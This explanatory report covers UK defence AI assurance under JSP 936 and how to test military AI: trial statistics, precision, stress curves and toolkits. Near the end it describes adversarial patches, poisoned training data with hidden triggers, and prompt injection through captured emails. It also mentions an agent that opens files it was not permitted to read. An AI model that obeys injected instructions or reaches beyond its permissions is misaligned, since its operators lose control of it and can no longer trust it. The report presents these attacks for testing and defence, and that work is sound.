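The DAIC has developed a central AI Assurance Framework to help teams organise their evidence. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, some organisations adapt it to their own work so that teams can build in the ethical principles from the start instead of trying to show compliance afterwards. The Navy and the UK Hydrographic Office need different evidence, but if each organisation has its own version, a moderate risk may not mean the same thing in both. A minority of organisations reported that they were not yet using AI and would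 adopt the DAIC's guidance when they had a use for it.

A model card is a standard record of what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it is known to fail. JSP 936 requires this kind of information for every model with a real-world application, and the Ministry has given its staff a template. The truck detector's card would list its operational design domain, its two errors in 33 test pictures and its tendency to mark tractors. An approver could use the card to question the estimate of four civilian vehicles in every 100. The card would not help with the rest of the calculation, because it would not describe the two controls, a tired analyst and a radio intercept.

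The DAIC's AI Practitioner's Handbook gives broader advice on developing AI in line with JSP 936. Burges Salmon, a law firm, recommends it to suppliers because it indicates how the Ministry expects them to design their systems and produce evidence. A team that followed the handbook's advice to keep reviewing risks would probably revisit its rating after a bad trial, even though the trial had not changed the system's scope.

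The Ministry planned to develop Part 2 of the directive during 2024. When it published Part 1 that November, it had only preliminary guidance, available internally. This included the model card template, a framework for managing ethical risk and sets of assurance questions for each stage of a system's life. The risk assessment toolkit now carries the Part 2 name, so at least some of Part 2 exists, but the Ministry has not made it public.

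The Ministry also promised to review Part 1 at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. In December 2025 officials were already considering how to strengthen the policy on responsible AI, and their advisers wanted it to focus more on cyber security and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The Ministry does not seem to have published a revised directive since then.

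### How the process has worked so far

The best public evidence is the Ministry's October 2025 report, *Laying the Groundwork*, which summarised the first annual statements. The main problem in every statement was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. This directly affects the ratings, because an organisation without the expertise to question a project team's estimate that analysts will reject 95% of civilian vehicles may simply accept it. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics.

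The UK Ministry of Defence found that local management of ethical risk varied but was "appropriate to ethical risks held", and that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. Both findings rest on organisations' assessments of themselves. The Ministry did not publish how many systems received each rating, how many had gone to ministers, or how many teams had halted their work. If many systems were rated just below the boundary between moderate and major, for example, that would suggest teams were scoring their projects to avoid outside scrutiny.

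One practical finding was that organisations had done well by appointing responsible AI officers at working level, with a clear route for passing problems up to the RAISO. The Ministry compared this to the way armed forces report safety incidents. In the artillery example, analysts might tell such an officer that they had stopped looking closely at the pictures, which senior officials would be unlikely to learn from an annual statement.

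Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined the requirements of JSP 936 in June 2026 and identified eight areas where organisations would find them hard to apply. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an AI-generated summary of their study, these areas include the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, interaction between people and AI, and ethics. Cockburn and Farrow concluded that the directive provides a foundation but that organisations need better methods, guidance and skills to apply it. Their structured reading of the directive can show where a requirement is hard to meet, but not how often project teams fail to meet it. Their concern about evidence fits the Ministry's own finding about skills, since an approver needs both evidence and skills to question a rating.

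Ministers have created a faster route for some projects. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) describes Taskforce RAID ("Rapid AI Development"), which has £100 million and "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". Drone Wars UK campaigns against the development of autonomous weapons and sees the taskforce as part of a dangerous rush. It is unclear from the quoted phrase whether the taskforce is exempt from JSP 936. If the exemptions cover the Investment Approvals Committee, they could remove one of the two bodies that the directive suggests for reviewing major risks, and the taskforce would need another way to have those risks approved.

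### The end of the ethics panel

The Ministry set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 to provide outside advice and criticism. Its members have included academics, an executive from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and the head of Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons. The panel helped to develop the five ethical principles. At first the Ministry kept the panel's work private. Drone Wars UK (2023) obtained some of the panel's papers through freedom of information requests and reported that independent members had repeatedly asked for more openness, while the Ministry refused to publish minutes. The Ministry later began to publish the minutes.

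The Ministry of Defence describes the panel as meeting "several times a year", but it met only twice in 2025, in February and on 3 December. At the December meeting, the Ministry had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel. Members asked to meet more often so that they could help shape policy, and officials agreed to draw up a regular schedule. That meeting may have been the panel's last, because Drone Wars UK reported in 2026 that the Ministry had replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group.

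The panel had no power to make decisions and did not approve individual systems, so the change does not remove a step from the approval process. But the Ministry may lose a group of outsiders who could read its internal guidance and object to it. That loss would matter more while the scale for rating risks remains unpublished. The new group's title alone is poor evidence that it will ignore ethics, and it could do the same job as the panel if it has independent members and sees the same papers.

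The Pentagon had a similar lapse. Its Responsible AI Working Council, which coordinates policy across the department, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of findings by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that they had run into problems the council could have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, had struggled to find out what other parts of the department were doing while they set up their own system of oversight. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible for the programme had also filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

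## How much testing is enough

JSP 936 gives no minimum number of trials. The UK Ministry of Defence wants stronger evidence where failure would be worse, but each team has to work out how many pictures, flights or hours of testing that requires. *Measuring Reliability*, a training card made with Dstl, refers teams to a library of past cases in Part 2 of JSP 936 to see what testing suited similar projects. Part 2 is not public, so outsiders can't check how many trials those projects ran.

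The amount of testing needed depends mainly on what the team wants to claim. A test large enough to show that the truck detector is wrong on fewer than one picture in ten is far too small to show that it is wrong on fewer than one in a thousand.

### Building the test

The team starts from the operational design domain (ODD). The Ministry wants requirements to describe the limits of the ODD and how common different conditions are within it, so "daylight, May to October" is not detailed enough. The unit should also estimate what share of its pictures will show, for example, woodland or the hour before dusk. Otherwise a detector that performs poorly at dusk could pass a test made up almost entirely of noon pictures. If the supplier first built the detector to count lorries on motorways, the team should also measure how much performance drops across the "military delta", the Ministry's term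 for the gap between civilian and military conditions.

The unit next needs to set performance targets. Suppose it now includes the limit on false alarms that it forgot earlier, and requires the detector to mark at least 95% of the pictures that contain a truck and at most 5% of those that don't. It also has to consider how many pictures the detector will process. If a drone sends back 10,000 pictures a day, even one error in a thousand would mean ten errors a day.

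The team then divides its data into three sets, for which British and American terms differ. JSP 936 uses "test data" for the set that developers use to decide when to stop training, while the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls it "validation" data. The set that developers must not learn from is "verification data" in Britain and "test data" in America. A British buyer who hears that a product scored 98% on test data should ask which set the supplier means.

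American developers typically set aside 10 to 30% of their data for testing. How they choose the test data matters as much as how much they set aside. A drone circling one truck might take 200 nearly identical pictures. If the supplier sets aside a fifth of all its pictures at random, about 40 pictures of that truck will end up in the test and 160 in training, and the detector can score well by recognising a truck and a field from its training data. The supplier can prevent this by keeping all the pictures from each flight together, either in training or in the test.

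The UK Ministry of Defence wants teams that split one dataset to check that each part has the same characteristics as the whole. This check catches an uneven split, but if every picture came from the same training area in Wiltshire, it will miss that flaw because all the parts share it. The Ministry therefore also wants separately collected verification data where possible. Even then, once developers have seen which pictures a detector got wrong and changed it in response, those pictures have helped to build the new version and can't provide an independent check of it.

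The verification team must also cover edge cases inside the ODD, such as a truck half hidden by trees, and conditions at the ODD's limits, such as the last days of October. The detector is not expected to find trucks in conditions outside the ODD, such as snow, but the Ministry requires evidence that it behaves safely when it receives pictures taken in them.

The safe way to fail depends on the system. The Ministry asks teams to consider whether theirs should "fail safe" or "fail operational", meaning keep working despite the fault. A ship's missile defence may need to fail operational. If the detector stopped marking pictures in snow, an analyst would take an unmarked picture to mean an empty road, so the detector would have to warn the analyst that it could not assess the picture.

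### Four properties of good data

The Ministry wants teams to show that their data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. It took these criteria from a 2021 survey of machine learning assurance by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson. Relevant data suit the task in its ODD, so roadside pictures of trucks are of little use for a drone. Complete data cover the range of possible inputs and reflect how often each occurs. Balanced data contain enough examples of rare things for the model to learn them. Accurate data match the real application, including the characteristics of its camera, and have carefully drawn boxes around the trucks.

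Completeness and balance can conflict. If one picture in a thousand shows a truck, a faithful sample of 10,000 pictures contains only about ten trucks, which is too few for a model to learn from. The supplier will add more, but a model trained on too many trucks may start to mistake hedges for trucks. The American guidebook calls this "giraffing", after image models whose training data contained so many giraffes that they reported giraffes in pictures without any.

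Testers have a similar conflict, and they can resolve it by using two sets of pictures. A set with many trucks lets them measure misses without collecting an enormous number of pictures of empty fields. A set with trucks at their natural frequency shows how many false alarms analysts will have to handle.

Artificial pictures can fill gaps, but they can also mislead a model. If a rendering program gives every truck slightly sharper edges than a real camera would, the detector may learn to look for sharp edges. The US Department of Defense suggests several checks. Testers can run principal components analysis, which finds the main ways in which data vary, on the real and artificial pictures separately. If the results differ greatly, the artificial pictures probably have a flaw. Testers can also check whether the model scores differently on the two kinds, and use explanation tools to see whether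 the same features drive its outputs on both.

Computer-generated images are better for finding a detector's failures than for estimating how often they happen. If the detector misses a rendered truck under camouflage netting, the team can put netting on a real truck and check. But even if it finds 3,000 rendered trucks in a row, the team learns little about how often it would miss real ones, because the result mostly reflects how the program renders trucks.

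### How many trials

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and one trial has no effect on the next. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p* to find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n*.

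After 33 pictures without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is still about 9%. To lower it to 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 trials without an error. If there is one error, the calculation must also include the probability of getting exactly one, which raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials.

The team can choose in advance how many failures to allow. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials has only a 5% chance of passing each test in the table, but a better system's chance of passing differs from test to test.

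| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 3,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 37% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 53% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 65% | 97% |

A system three times better than the requirement will probably fail the shortest test. The extra trials in the longer tests mainly reduce the chance that a good system fails through bad luck, which benefits both the supplier and the buyer.

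The team must choose the test before it sees the results. Suppose it plans 3,000 trials, has one failure, and then decides to continue to 4,700. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials now has a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to nearly 8%. Repeating the whole test raises the chance even more. A supplier that enters the same inadequate system for five separate tests has a 23% chance of passing at least one, so an approver should ask how many tests there were.

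A few people could label 3,000 pictures for a test in a couple of weeks, but an uncrewed vehicle that can complete two runs a day would need more than four years for 3,000 runs. Teams testing operational systems therefore either accept a weaker claim or rely heavily on simulation.

### Trials that resemble each other

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent trials, but pictures from one flight are strongly dependent on each other. If the detector finds a truck in one frame, it will probably find the same truck in the next, taken a second later in the same light.

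As a rough guide, statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *r* measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated trials to 1 for identical ones. For example, if a test uses 100 frames from each of 30 flights and *r* is 0.5, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 59 independent ones. If the system fails on none of them, the test shows a failure rate below about 5%, compared with the 0.1% that the simple rule would give. If *r* is only 0.1, the frames are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the bound is about 1%. A team that wants better evidence should therefore add more flights before taking more frames from the same flights.

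The same 3,000 trials provide weaker evidence about particular conditions. Three kinds of terrain, three levels of light and two heights make 18 combinations, with about 167 trials in each. If no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for any one combination is about 1.8%. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in every combination would take about 54,000 trials.

Engineers usually avoid such numbers by testing selected points and assuming that performance changes smoothly between them. The US Department of Defense warns that this method makes machine learning systems look more predictable than they are and can miss their worst behaviour. The detector might work at 100 and 300 metres but fail at 200.

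Testing on more images doesn't help if they differ from the images the system will process in use. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program that had performed well in good conditions. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program started with data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time, though its own confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

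This is one officer's summary, and it doesn't give the number of trials. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't show which change reduced the program's accuracy. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% in real conditions, but Simpson was describing a test. His example still illustrates a problem that a larger sample can't fix. Thousands more pictures from the first sensor would have narrowed the estimate for that sensor, but the testers would have learned nothing about the second. Users who relied on low confidence to warn them of errors would also have missed the problem.

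In Britain, the rule that makes teams analyse the differences when a model moves to new hardware would also cover a change of sensor.

### Ten trucks in 10,000 pictures

Suppose the detector exactly meets both of the unit's targets, 95% sensitivity (also called recall) and 95% specificity. This means it marks 95% of the pictures that contain a truck and leaves 95% of the others unmarked. On a quiet day, the drone sends back 10,000 pictures, ten of which contain a truck.

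The detector will find nine or ten of the ten pictures that contain a truck. It will also mark 5% of the other 9,990 pictures, which is about 500 false alarms. On average, 9.5 of the roughly 509 marked pictures contain a truck, so the detector's precision, the share of its marks that are right, is just under 2%.

In general, if a fraction *f* of pictures contain a target:

precision = (sensitivity × *f*) / (sensitivity × *f* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *f*))

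When *f* is small, false alarms outnumber correct detections however good the sensitivity is. Accuracy, the share of all pictures judged correctly, hides this problem. The detector is 95% accurate, while a program that never marked anything would be 99.9% accurate. The American guidebook gives a similar example of a model that always predicts no imminent terrorist attack and is "99.99999 percent accurate but useless".

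A precision of 2% may be acceptable for an intelligence system. At ten seconds a picture, an analyst would need about 28 hours to look through all 10,000 pictures, but less than an hour and a half to look through the 509 the system marked. The system would miss one truck every two days, and the analyst might miss more after hundreds of false alarms. If an operational system with the same precision passed its marks straight to the artillery, 98% of the proposed targets would be wrong.

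If the unit wanted half of the marks to be right, the detector could wrongly mark only about one in 1,000 of the pictures without trucks. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes about 3,000 such pictures without a false alarm. Testing sensitivity takes fewer pictures, but they must contain trucks. If the detector finds the truck in each of 59 independent pictures, the team can claim a sensitivity above 95%. With one miss, it needs 93 pictures. At the natural rate of one truck per 1,000 pictures, the team would have to collect about 59,000 pictures to get 59 with trucks.

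The test set will therefore contain extra trucks, which helps measure sensitivity but gives the wrong precision for real use. If half the test pictures contain trucks, the same detector has a precision of 95%. A supplier could truthfully quote that figure to a unit that will get a precision of 2%. The unit should take sensitivity and specificity from the test and calculate precision using its own estimate of how rare trucks are.

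The supplier can also make the detector more cautious, so that it marks fewer objects but misses more targets. Developers often choose a setting using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number but gives them equal weight. The US Department of Defense points out that the two are not equally important in most real missions, and wants testers to ask the forces which matters more. An analyst searching for missile launchers might accept hundreds of false alarms to avoid one miss, but a gunner should not.

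### At least as good as what it replaces

When AI replaces an existing method, UK Ministry of Defence teams must consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be appropriate to show that the AI is "Globally At Least Equivalent" (GALE) to that method. The training card sets a stricter standard, that AI "must, at a minimum" be as reliable as the people or systems it replaces, but the card is only an aid to discussion, whereas the directive is policy.

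The standard is attractive because nobody has to defend an abstract limit such as 1 in 1,000. But the directive doesn't define "globally". French railway engineers have a similar rule that a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces, so it can be worse in some respects if it is better in others. If "globally" is read that way, the truck detector could meet the standard while being worse than the analysts at the hardest part of the job. Suppose that of 1,000 pictures, 900 show open ground and 100 show woodland. The analysts get 8% of the open-ground pictures and 28% of the woodland pictures wrong, a total of 100 errors. The detector gets 2% and 42% wrong, a total of 60.

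If the enemy then moves its trucks into the woods and half the pictures show woodland, the analysts make 180 errors and the detector makes 220. The detector is no longer equivalent, although neither its software nor the analysts' skill has changed. A team using the standard should therefore compare the detector with the analysts in each important set of conditions as well as overall, particularly conditions an opponent can choose.

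The comparison also needs a figure for human performance. Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in imagery, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeated. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The fair comparison for that lower rate is analysts' accuracy on the same images, rather than the 84%, because people also see less through cloud.

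To score an analyst, testers need to know what was really in each picture, and for pictures from operations they usually rely on another analyst to tell them. If the people who label the pictures miss a well-hidden truck and the detector finds it, testers will wrongly count this as an error by the detector. Staging the scenes with known vehicles solves this but makes the test less realistic.

Test conditions can also favour either the analysts or the AI. Analysts who know someone is scoring them may be more careful than they are at the end of a night shift. But they normally know what was on the road yesterday and what the radio intercepts suggest, and a test with isolated pictures removes that context.

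The frequency of targets also affects how well people find them. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for target objects missed about 7% of them when half the images had a target and about 30% when one in a hundred did. A baseline from a test in which many images contain trucks would probably greatly overstate how well the analysts perform when trucks are rare.

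Finally, failing to find a difference between a tool and analysts is poor evidence that they are equally accurate. If the tool errs on 20% of pictures and analysts on 10%, a test in which each judges 33 pictures will usually show no statistically significant difference. The team has to decide how much worse the tool could be and still count as equivalent, then rule out a larger gap. Suppose both really err on 10%, and the team wants 95% confidence that the tool is at most two percentage points worse. For an 80% chance of passing, the tool has to judge about 2,800 pictures and the analysts another 2,800, or fewer if they judge the same pictures and tend to err on the same ones. Few units can spare analysts for that, so most claims of equivalence will probably rest on smaller tests.

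### What American guidance adds

The United States has published much more than Britain about how to test military AI. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) found no "standard and repeatable process" in the Department of the Air Force for testing AI or bringing it into service. One speaker told the study committee that the department's testers were "not classically trained to do this". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published a framework for testing AI models in 2024. The guidebook for developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system, came out in February 2025.

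The guidebook's most useful addition is its distinction between average and worst-case performance. The 3/*n* calculation covers only the average. A detector that errs on one picture in 2,000 would probably satisfy a unit that asked for no more than one error in 1,000, even if all its errors involved the same type of truck. Aircraft engineers know from physics that an aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound, so they know to test most closely there. No theory predicts where such changes occur in most machine learning, so the Department recommends searching for them with adversarial testing, in which testers use each result to choose the next attempt. Mathematicians can sometimes also calculate a limit on how large a model's errors can be.

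The Department also wants testers involved much earlier than usual. They should ideally help to divide the data and should know what measure the developers optimised, since a model trained to maximise accuracy may have learned to ignore rare targets. They must also ask whether a dataset is suitable for training, whether it suits the intended mission, and what other missions it could support. In the MOD, the answer to that last question would help a model's owner decide whether another unit could reuse the model.

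The Department is keen on simulation but cautious about it. Simulated runs can cover dangerous situations, as well as thousands of combinations that live tests never could. But the simulation needs the system's actual software and realistic sensor inputs, and testers have to check the results against live tests, which will probably cover only a small part of the conditions. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (May 2025) covers ways to quantify the remaining uncertainty and deal with unbalanced data. The AI guidebook warns that such methods can't validate a simulation in regions where there are no live results and the system may behave erratically. Simulation therefore can't replace all four years of live testing for the uncrewed vehicle with two test runs a day.

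These guidebooks are advisory. For operational testing, in which representative users try a system in realistic conditions, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets responsibilities and procedures specifically for AI. For developmental testing, the Department still said on its website in May 2026 that formally approved policy was "not yet available" and referred readers to the guidebook. Britain, by contrast, has a binding directive but little published detail on how to meet it.

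The February 2025 guidebook doesn't seem to have a successor. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries up to April 2026, lists no later guide to testing AI. But the Pentagon plans wider changes. DOT&E, its operational test office, promised in its *2025 Annual Report* to "reexamine and overhaul" its policy, guidance and manuals. GAO, the congressional auditor, reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year.

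Any new rules will have to fit Hegseth's order to give the forces new models within 30 days of release. In that time, a team with a good set of verification pictures could run 3,000 trials of a new truck detector, but a team with one uncrewed vehicle could complete only about 60 test runs. If none of those runs failed, the second team could claim a failure rate below about 5%.

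## Testing under degraded and hostile conditions

The trials discussed so far measure how often a system fails in the conditions its buyer expects. In a stress test, engineers worsen those conditions until the system fails, so its users know when to stop relying on it. Adversarial testers look for the inputs that do the most damage, as an enemy would.

### Finding an operating boundary

*How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, a guide from the American software company Kitware, describes the basic procedure. Testers take a working model and a set of pictures, worsen one condition (such as fog, blur, electronic noise or camera angle) in steps, and run the model at each step to find where its performance breaks down.

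Suppose the team testing the truck detector has 400 pictures, each showing a truck and taken on a separate flight. The team uses software to add fog to all of them and counts how many trucks the detector finds. The unit's target is still 95%.

| Visibility | Trucks found out of 400 | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 392 | 98% |
| 5 km | 390 | 97.5% |
| 3 km | 388 | 97% |
| 2 km | 384 | 96% |
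| 1.5 km | 368 | 92% |
| 1 km | 296 | 74% |
| 500 m | 120 | 30% |

The detection rate falls below the target as visibility drops from 2 km to 1.5 km. But with only 400 pictures, the true miss rate at 2 km could be as high as 6%. At 3 km it is unlikely to exceed 4.8%, so the team sets the boundary there. Another reason to stay well above 1.5 km is that the detection rate falls by 18 percentage points over the next 500 metres, so a small error in the weather report could make a big difference.

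The analysts need an instruction based on something they can check, such as the reported visibility. It might read, "If visibility is below 3 km, treat unmarked pictures as unsearched and look at them yourself." They can still use the detector's marks in fog, since the test found missed trucks rather than false alarms. The team has to measure false alarms separately, on foggy pictures without trucks, because a detector that marked every foggy picture would find all 400 trucks but be useless to the analysts.

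Simulated fog may be easier or harder for the detector than real fog, so the unit should also fly the drone on some misty days. If the detector finds only 111 of 120 trucks (92.5%) at 3 km, the simulated fog was probably too easy. The unit should then move the boundary to 5 km and test there too.

*Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, the manual for Kitware's NRTK toolkit, advises testers to set their thresholds before running the test. Otherwise a team could look at the curve and choose a target that the product happens to meet. The manual also warns that conditions can interact. The detector might pass in mist at noon and in clear air at dusk, yet fail in mist at dusk, so an instruction based only on noon pictures should include that limit.

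### Measurements on military vehicles

*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, includes curves of this kind for pictures of 18 types of military vehicle. The researchers hid more and more of each picture behind grey marks, in steps of 5%. Small dots represented snow, streaks represented rain, and bars or a large block represented trees and buildings.

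One model identified 81% of the clear pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when bars hid about 80% of the picture, but by 60 points when streaks of rain hid the same amount. Heat maps of a similar model suggest why. With a large block in the way, the model still relied on the visible part of the vehicle, but with rain it relied increasingly on the background. Testers therefore can't predict the loss of accuracy just from how much of a picture is hidden.

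In the same experiment, extra training made another model much more accurate on clear pictures but barely more accurate in snow. The researchers trained the model's final layer on 16 pictures of each vehicle type. Its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 56% to 88%, but its robustness score for snow fell from 54% to 36%. That score is the average accuracy across all levels of snow, divided by the accuracy on clear pictures, so the model's average accuracy in snow was about 30% before the training and 32% after. Because this is an average across all levels, the training may still have made the model less accurate in heavy snow.

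These averages include levels of snow that no unit would care about, where the marks hide nearly the whole picture. A buyer choosing between the two models should compare them only at the levels of snow it expects. The researchers also ran each test only once, and grey dots are a crude imitation of snow.

Some of the same researchers tested the 81% model on 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three videos filmed in Ukraine (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*). The model was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and only 45% on the third. A single average would have hidden the poor result on the third video. The researchers attributed the variation to the quality of the videos.

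A stress curve covers only the conditions testers thought to include. To find others, they can sort a model's errors by what the pictures have in common. Alblas and colleagues had AI models group pictures by their surroundings and briefly describe each group. This identified artificial damage that the researchers had added to photographs of dogs, but on military pictures the descriptions of different groups overlapped. The researchers concluded that the method could speed up testing but the results did not yet justify automating it fully, so someone still has to look through the failures.

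Project Maven is the best-known case of a model being used in conditions it was not ready for. York (2024), in *NYT*, an article for the Kyiv Independent, repeated Bloomberg's figures, in which Maven's accuracy fell from about 60% to 30% in snow. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, said that when Russia invaded in February 2022, the algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans collected more satellite pictures and had the models retrained overnight.

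The figures are old and don't show how well Maven performs today. But testers could have found the weakness before the war with a few hundred pictures of snowy terrain, if somebody had considered that Maven might be used in a cold country.

### Attacks that testers imitate

An enemy can choose the input that does the most harm, unlike fog, which affects every truck on a road. Some attacks change a model's answer by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice, but they usually require access to the digital data. Someone without that access may still be able to hide a vehicle from a detector, or make the detector call it something else, by putting a printed pattern on or near the vehicle.

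An enemy can also attack a model before the buyer receives it, for example by planting misleading examples in the training data. The model may then behave normally until a particular feature appears in a picture. The truck detector could pass a test of 3,000 ordinary pictures and still have this flaw, so the team also needs records of where the training data came from and who could have changed it.

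Language models may also follow instructions hidden in a document they were only supposed to read. For example, an intelligence tool that summarises captured emails might follow instructions that the enemy wrote into them.

The work that DASA and Dstl bought from Advai covered several of these attacks, including ways to confuse AI without people noticing. Advai later worked on printed patterns, which its chief executive, David Sully, said might make a drone's AI read a van as a tree or miss a vehicle entirely. According to DASA, Advai was completing a second phase directly with Dstl by April 2025. It could by then make patterns that worked with or without knowledge of a model's internal workings, and that looked like existing patterns instead of standing out.

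If an attacker does not need to know how a model works, keeping its design secret is weak protection. And if the patterns can look ordinary, testers who try only garish ones will underestimate the threat. But DASA published no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the patterns fooled a detector in the field.

Simulation results may not carry over to the field. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) compared several placements of printed patterns designed to fool a detector that looks for vehicles from the air. The placement that worked best in simulation was not the best outdoors, so a team that relied on the simulation would have prepared for the wrong threat. They tested only one fairly old detector, and the ranking may not hold for others.

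*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared defences that protect detectors from printed patterns and found that attackers who adapt to a defence can often get past it. Some defences held up better, including ones with a random element, which makes it harder to design an attack around them. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that software that detects such patterns is hard to make robust with common remedies, such as adding noise or altered pictures to the training data. When a supplier says it has hardened a model, an approver should ask which attacks the supplier used and whether the testers then adapted those attacks to get around the new defence.

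Adversarial results also need different statistics. Suppose testers try 20 printed patterns on the truck detector and one works. As with the netting, an enemy can use that pattern on every truck, so its existence matters more than the 5% success rate. If none of the 20 works, the 3/*n* rule from ordinary testing doesn't apply, because the patterns are not a random sample of those an enemy might try. The team can claim only that the detector withstood those 20 patterns, from testers with a certain amount of skill, time and access to the model.

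### The tools

According to Carruthers, engineers use Advai's testing library, Advai Versus, to find a model's "operational boundaries" by looking for failures caused by natural problems, such as skewed or foggy images, and by small deliberate changes to the input. They then set the model's operating limits based on where it failed. This is broadly the procedure in the fog example, with attacks added. For language models, the company claims only that it can "immunise client LLMs against similar attacks" to those it has tried, and the article gives no test results to support this.

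The Pentagon has published far more about its own tools. Its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) programme, funded from the 2023 to the 2029 financial year, pays for testing software. It serves military testers, laboratories, companies and universities, according to OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation*, the manual for an application that brings the tools together. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs the programme and lists it as a resource on its *Testing and Evaluation* page. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* and CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) describe most of the components below.

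| Component | What testers use it for |
|---|---|
| DataEval | Finding biases, duplicates and outliers in a dataset, estimating how much error no model could avoid, and comparing training data with data from operations |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) | Worsening pictures in realistic ways, such as haze, blur or sensor noise |
| HEART | Running adversarial attacks on a model |
| XAITK | Showing which parts of a picture most affected the output |
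| RealLabel | Finding pictures that people have probably labelled wrongly |
| Gradient | Producing standard test reports |
| MAITE | Connecting models, datasets and tools from different makers |

IBM built HEART by extending its own open-source attack library for military uses such as drones and surveillance, according to DATAWorks' *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. MAITE helps separate tools work together but does no testing itself. Its developers wrote it because testers were spending time on fragile, improvised code to connect those tools.

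A team could use these tools for most of the work on the truck detector. DataEval would help it find out if, for example, trucks appear only on muddy roads in the data, in which case the detector might have learned to recognise mud instead of trucks. The team could then use NRTK to make the fog curve and XAITK to see whether the detector was relying on the mud. The team would still need its own good pictures of the vehicle it wants to detect, because the tools can't produce evidence about that vehicle from pictures of a different one.

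NRTK's *Validation and Trust* says that the toolkit is unsuitable for certification, for predicting exact performance in the field or as the only check on a model. As of February 2026, the developers were still collecting real degraded pictures to compare with the simulated ones. The default settings assume ordinary colour cameras, so infrared and radar pictures need other parameters. Applying blur and then noise may also give a different picture from the one a real camera produces when both occur at once.

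The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) lists several commercial and open-source tools for adversarial testing. It also describes safeAI-kit, from the German company IABG, which covers data, performance, robustness, explanations and uncertainty. Most of the kit's methods need only a model's outputs, although some give more detail with access to the model's internal workings. A buyer can therefore do much of the testing even if the supplier keeps the design secret. But a buyer that tests only the outputs may miss attacks that an enemy could make with a stolen copy of the model.

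JATIC's tools mostly test image recognition. Kitware is developing a separate toolkit, MAGNET, for generative AI, according to its *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance*. Armed forces are adopting generative AI before MAGNET is finished. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

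### Language models and agents

Testers of a language model that summarises intelligence reports can check what share of its statements the reports support, which important facts it leaves out and whether it indicates when the reports don't answer a question. They can also hide instructions in some of the reports and see whether the model follows them. Checking the format of the incoming text doesn't help, because a harmful instruction may be written in ordinary English.

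An agent also takes actions, such as searching databases, using other software or giving tasks to other agents, so testers have to score the sequence of steps as well as the result. An agent might produce a good supply plan after opening files it had no permission to read, and testers who graded only the plan would give it full marks.

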